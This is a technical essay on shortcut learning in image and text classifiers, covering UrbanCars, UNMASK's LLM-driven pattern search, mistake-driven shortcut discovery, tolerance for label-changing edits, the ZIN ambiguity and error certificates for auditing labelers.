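Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the image dataset UrbanCars to study classifiers that face two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object are also each either urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or country (a forest road, a cow). In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object, independently of the background.

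The *gap* for a group is the classifier's accuracy on that group minus its average accuracy across groups, weighted by their proportions in the training set. The table gives the gaps for ResNet-50 with ordinary training, in the original experiment and on the version of the dataset rebuilt in *Peel, Don't Whack*.

| Unusual for the car | Share of training images | Gap, rebuilt version | Gap, original |
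|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.75% | −8.3 points | −15.3 points |
| Object | 4.75% | −10.1 points | −11.2 points |
| Background and object | 0.25% | −61.4 points | −69.2 points |

In the rebuilt version, average accuracy is 98.5%. An auditor who tested the two shortcuts separately and added the losses would expect a drop of about 18 points when both mislead. Accuracy actually falls to 37%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

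Li and colleagues call the other half of the pattern the *Whac-a-Mole effect*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They used group DRO, the method that minimizes the loss on the worst group, and varied which shortcuts it had labels for:

| Shortcut labels used | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
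| Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Labels for one shortcut sharply reduced or nearly eliminated that shortcut's gap, but more than doubled the gap for the other. Results still improved in the case where both shortcuts mislead, as the rule predicts.

The rule comes from a linear model, but it also predicts the direction of most changes in deep networks. In one experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a network had to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a colored border. Removing reliance on one shortcut changed a group's accuracy significantly in 72.5% of 512 cases, and 97.6% of those changes had the predicted sign. The rule wrongly predicted no change for groups in which every misleading shortcut had already lost its influence. Their accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average, because the network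 was bad at recognizing the animals themselves and the agreeing shortcuts had been correcting some of its answers.

A test set should therefore include items on which several shortcuts mislead at once. Someone usually has to construct these items, because a random sample of 1,000 images with UrbanCars' training proportions would contain only two or three of them.

Auditors who edit items should look at changes in the labeler's scores as well as its answers. In the example with A and B, reversing A on an ordinary item lowers the total from 3.7 to 0.7 without changing the answer. When the cat-and-dog images had eight shortcuts, a test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven shortcuts outweighed the edited one. A test that measured changes in the score found all eight. Some model judges return only a choice, so an auditor would have to edit two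 or more features together to test them.

Images where both shortcuts mislead may add few bad labels to the pool. If the classifier from the rebuilt version labeled 8,000 images with the same proportions, it would get about 120 wrong. Both shortcuts would mislead on only 20 of the images, and the classifier would get about 13 of those wrong. The student would then have only about seven correctly labeled images of this kind to learn from, which could matter a lot if such images are common where the student is used.

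### Asking a language model for candidates

Shortcuts can go unnoticed even in widely used data. Li and colleagues found that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to every test photograph, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network became much more likely to predict "carton". The carton photographs in ImageNet's own validation set have no watermark, so the only hint of the shortcut in the standard test was an unusually low score on cartons. Lee, Liu and colleagues note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that researchers often find such shortcuts by chance or intuition.

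UNMASK, the program that Ravuru and Srivastava built for text classifiers, makes the search more systematic:

1. A language model reads a sample of 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. The program repairs or discards faulty code and merges near-duplicates. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
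3. It then looks at examples where a pattern is present but the label it predicts is wrong. If the classifier gives that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the program concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

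The last step is needed because a classifier may not use a pattern that is common in its training data. In MNLI, for instance, pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis have about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa used this pattern.

UNMASK selected ten patterns from MNLI and confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data. An auditor can't assume that a labeler and its student share a shortcut just because they learned from similar examples.

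Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. The best method raised BERT's overall score on HANS, the template set for word overlap, by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points to 78.6%. BERT's score varied by more than four points between runs. A model can also score 65% overall with as little as 30% on the counterexamples.

Most of the patterns were already known. They included three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and the length of the hypothesis. Recovering known shortcuts is a sensible first check on a new method, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose these models partly because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use. But the language model that proposed the patterns was probably trained on text describing the same shortcuts, so the result is weak evidence that UNMASK would find new ones in an unfamiliar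 task.

CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, allows a rough measure of coverage. People have annotated it for eight demographic identities, and classifiers tend to associate mentions of them with toxic language. UNMASK recovered six of the eight without seeing the annotations, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words that predict the label found only insults. Retraining BERT using UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers reached with hand-labeled groups.

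UNMASK found no shortcut that BERT used on movie-review sentiment. Its statistical filter selected ten features for each of two datasets, and 13 of the 20 appeared often enough to test with edits. None of the 13 had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because the features were sentiment words, which are part of what makes a review positive or negative.

The empty result is reassuring about those words, but it doesn't show that BERT has no shortcuts for sentiment. An edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other signs of approval, so BERT can still get the answer right without the original word. The BERT model in the IMDb contrast-set experiment gave the same answer for about 22% of reviews before and after an edit that reversed their sentiment. Something in the unchanged text may have misled it, and UNMASK's features would not have revealed what.

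For preference labels, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the proposal and statistics steps, on the six parts of RewardBench2, a successor to RewardBench. Several patterns predicted which answer the benchmark marks as better:

| Part of RewardBench2 | What predicted the benchmark's choice |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, mainly in the rejected answers |
| Safety | An apologetic refusal (odds ratio of 161) |
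| Ties | Length (odds ratio of 2.0) |
| Mathematics | A teacher-like opening |
| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates |

The experiment did not include a reward model, so these findings describe only the benchmark. They still show how a labeler could score well without judging substance. For instance, a labeler that rewarded every apologetic refusal would do well on the safety part, but it might also prefer refusals when the question is harmless.

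UNMASK can only find patterns that can be written in a line of code, so it misses most shortcuts that depend on topic, style or meaning. When several patterns occur in the same example, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern alone.

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) searches images for a wider range of shortcuts. A model tags each image from a vocabulary of more than 4,000 tags, and GPT-4o picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class, which for a car might include "path", "tree" and "hydrant". To check which tags matter, the researchers looked for those whose presence goes with above-average accuracy. This is only a correlation, like the one SpurLens measures.

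### Starting from the model's mistakes

A program can also start with the examples that are difficult for a model. For each class, the mistake-driven version of the method in *Peel, Don't Whack* compares images that the model got wrong or nearly got wrong with the training images that it got right with the most confidence. In Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbird images had a water background, compared with none of the confidently classified ones.

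A vision-language model describes the images, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that difficult images show a waterfront more often. A filter discards hypotheses about the object itself. The program then adds or removes the suspected feature and checks whether the model's score changes more than it does after an irrelevant edit.

The choice of irrelevant edit made a large difference. The original test compared each edit with a small change in brightness or blur, and it rejected none of the 89 first-round hypotheses. The confident images had been chosen for their extreme scores, so almost any large edit would lower those scores. The test even confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one water background for another. When the author used placebo edits as the comparison, none of the placebos passed, and all the first-round hypotheses still did.

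The search named the background in Waterbirds, both shortcuts in UrbanCars, and gender in CelebA. Removing the shortcuts was harder. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining on edited images:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Benchmark's own edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds with a watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

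In the third column, the language model only had to match its hypotheses to a short list of existing edits for these benchmarks, such as swapping the background. Those results are evidence that it can recognize a shortcut on the list. The last column is closer to what an auditor would face with a new dataset. In that column, the editing program often failed to change the shortcut, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits turned a background into the opposite kind.

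This kind of search also needs model errors to work from. In one version of Spawrious, another image dataset, the available images came from the same locations as the training images, not those used in the final test, and the model got at most five wrong per class. The search produced vague hypotheses such as "scattered background". It also did poorly on MNLI, where it confirmed only features of style. Training on the edits it selected gave a HANS score of 62.8%, compared with 64.7% for training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting without any search.

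An auditor without gold labels can instead look at items where the labeler has low confidence or where two copies of it disagree. In all nine runs that used the benchmarks' own edits, this version confirmed the same shortcuts as the version with labels. It might do worse if the labeler has high confidence in its wrong answers, or if its copies all make the same mistakes, as the copies of RoBERTa often did in ANLI.

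Other programs, such as Domino and PlaneSpot, convert each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, then look for groups of similar images with many errors. To explain the errors, a person looks at a group and tries to describe what its images have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are correct. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs from COCO. Each group contained one kind of object, such as a giraffe or an airplane, that a model often failed to detect. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes. The students wrote down what they thought was causing the errors, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other photographs that fit each description. They counted a description as correct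 if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

The descriptions fit significantly more of the photographs for both programs than for the random mistakes. For correctness, only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. The correctness figures cover the 136 of the 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough other photographs to check.

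Johnson and colleagues found no relationship between how many of a group's images a description fits and whether the description is correct. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Domino and PlaneSpot search for images with errors, so they can pick out the failures from a category that the model usually handles well. For example, they could group 20 stop signs in the snow that the model missed, even if it found 500 others in the snow.

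People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

Clustering is therefore useful for generating hypotheses, which an auditor should test on new items, including some that might contradict them. Even a confirmed weakness isn't necessarily a shortcut, as the results on Animals vs. Plants showed.

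### Edits that change the correct label

UNMASK and the method in *Peel, Don't Whack* both depend on edits that don't change the correct label. Each uses an automatic *validator* to reject edits that do, but validators make mistakes. When a validator accepts a label-changing edit into a test set, a correct prediction can be counted as an error. In training data, such an edit teaches the model that the core is less reliable than it is, much as partial edits did in Joshi and He's analysis.

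How many such mistakes a classifier can tolerate depends on the shortcuts that the edits have not dealt with. Let $p$ be the core's reliability, meaning how often it agrees with the label, and let $\delta$ be the share of accepted edits that changed the core but kept the old label. Training on these edits lowers the core's apparent reliability to

$$p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta.$$

In the linear model, this has to stay above $r$, the combined reliability of the remaining shortcuts. The largest tolerable share of bad edits is therefore

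$$\delta^* = \frac{p - r}{2p - 1}.$$

With a core reliability of 0.95 and one remaining shortcut with a reliability of 0.8, the limit is $0.15/0.9$, or about 17%. If several shortcuts remain, the odds that correspond to $r$ are the product of their individual odds. Two shortcuts, each with a reliability of 0.8, have combined odds of $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, so $r = 16/17$ and the limit falls to about 1%. If no shortcuts remain, $r = 0.5$ and the limit is 50%.

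Unequal classes also lower the limit on bad edits. If one label applies to 80% of the examples, the effect on the rarer class is the same as adding another shortcut with a reliability of 0.8. The author did not account for this when first predicting a limit of 10% for Waterbirds with a watermark and edits that covered only the background. In the experiment, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Accounting for the unequal classes gives a limit of 3%, which fits the result better, but the author made this correction after seeing the failure. For the cat-and-dog network, accuracy declined gradually as bad edits increased, with no sharp limit.

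In the most extreme case, one bad edit can make a model ignore the core completely. This can happen when the remaining shortcuts always agree with the label in training and the model trains until it fits every example. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero. A genuine example where one of those shortcuts disagrees with the label would prevent this, and regularization can too.

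In a check of 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, 94 preserved the correct label. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 2% to 13%. A failure rate in that range would be acceptable with one remaining shortcut in the example above, but not with two.

### Two explanations for the same data

Better editing and more examples can't remove the last obstacle. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with images of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. In the training data, the label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time and with its color 85% of the time:

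| Agrees with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and color | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Color only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

At least two explanations fit these numbers exactly. The first is that shape determines the label, with 25% noise, and color is a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. The second is that color determines the label, with 15% noise, and shape is a shortcut that agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. The mixed data alone can't show which explanation is right, however many examples there are. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar ambiguity exists for data of this kind in general.

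They also trained models on both versions and tested them on data where the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy when shape determines the label | Accuracy when color determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the groups from a biased model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which is told which half each example came from | 66.4% | 84.7% |

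EIIL assumes whatever an ordinary model learns first is the shortcut. This works when color is the shortcut and fails badly when it isn't. IRM does well in both cases because it can detect that one feature's relationship to the label differs between the two halves.

*Peel, Don't Whack* puts the problem more starkly. On images where shape and color disagree, the correct label under one explanation is the wrong label under the other, assuming for simplicity that the true determining feature gives the right label. Any classifier's accuracies on these images under the two explanations add up to 100%, so it can't do better than guessing under both at once.

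The missing information has to come from somewhere, such as a record of where or when each example was collected, or a person's judgment that an edit preserves the label. The automated searches mostly rely on a language model to classify features as relevant or irrelevant, and it can be wrong. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, the filter in the mistake-driven search classified "blonde hair" as part of the context, which would make the correct feature a candidate for removal.

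Looking inside the model leaves the same ambiguity. Lee and colleagues describe a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors in this text responds equally to men, so other examples are needed to tell whether the model infers gender from profession. Lee and colleagues think that methods for looking inside models could one day reveal shortcuts without special test sets, but that current methods are too unreliable.

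Once someone has decided which edits preserve the label, it is possible to give a guarantee about those edits. The certificate in *Peel, Don't Whack* bounds a model's error on any mixture of ordinary data and valid edits:

$$\text{error on the mixture} \le \text{error on ordinary data} + \max_t \frac{c_t}{1 - \delta_t}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of accepted edits of type $t$ that change the model's answer, and $\delta_t$ is an upper limit, based on checking a sample, on the share of those edits that are bad. The full version adds margins for sampling error. Suppose a labeler has an error rate of 3% and changes its answer after 2% of edits, and at most 6% of the edits are bad. The bound is about 5% before the margins. If the auditor uses 1,000 ordinary items and 1,000 edits, the margins raise it to about 14%. In the experiments on Waterbirds with a watermark, the bounds were 7.8% to 8.9%,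 while the measured error rates were below 2%.

The certificate requires fresh data that was not used to find the shortcuts. It also assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on the content of the example. If the validator accepted edits only for items that the model gets wrong, the model could fail on every edited item while the bound stayed low.

Even when these conditions hold, the certificate doesn't cover shortcuts that have no edit, or combinations of edits. The classifier with shortcuts A and B could pass almost perfectly. If both shortcuts always agree with the label in the ordinary data, reversing either one alone never changes the classifier's answer, so $c_t$ is zero for both types of edit, but the classifier still gets every item wrong when both shortcuts point to the wrong label. An edit that reverses both would expose the failure, but only someone who already suspected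 both shortcuts could write it.
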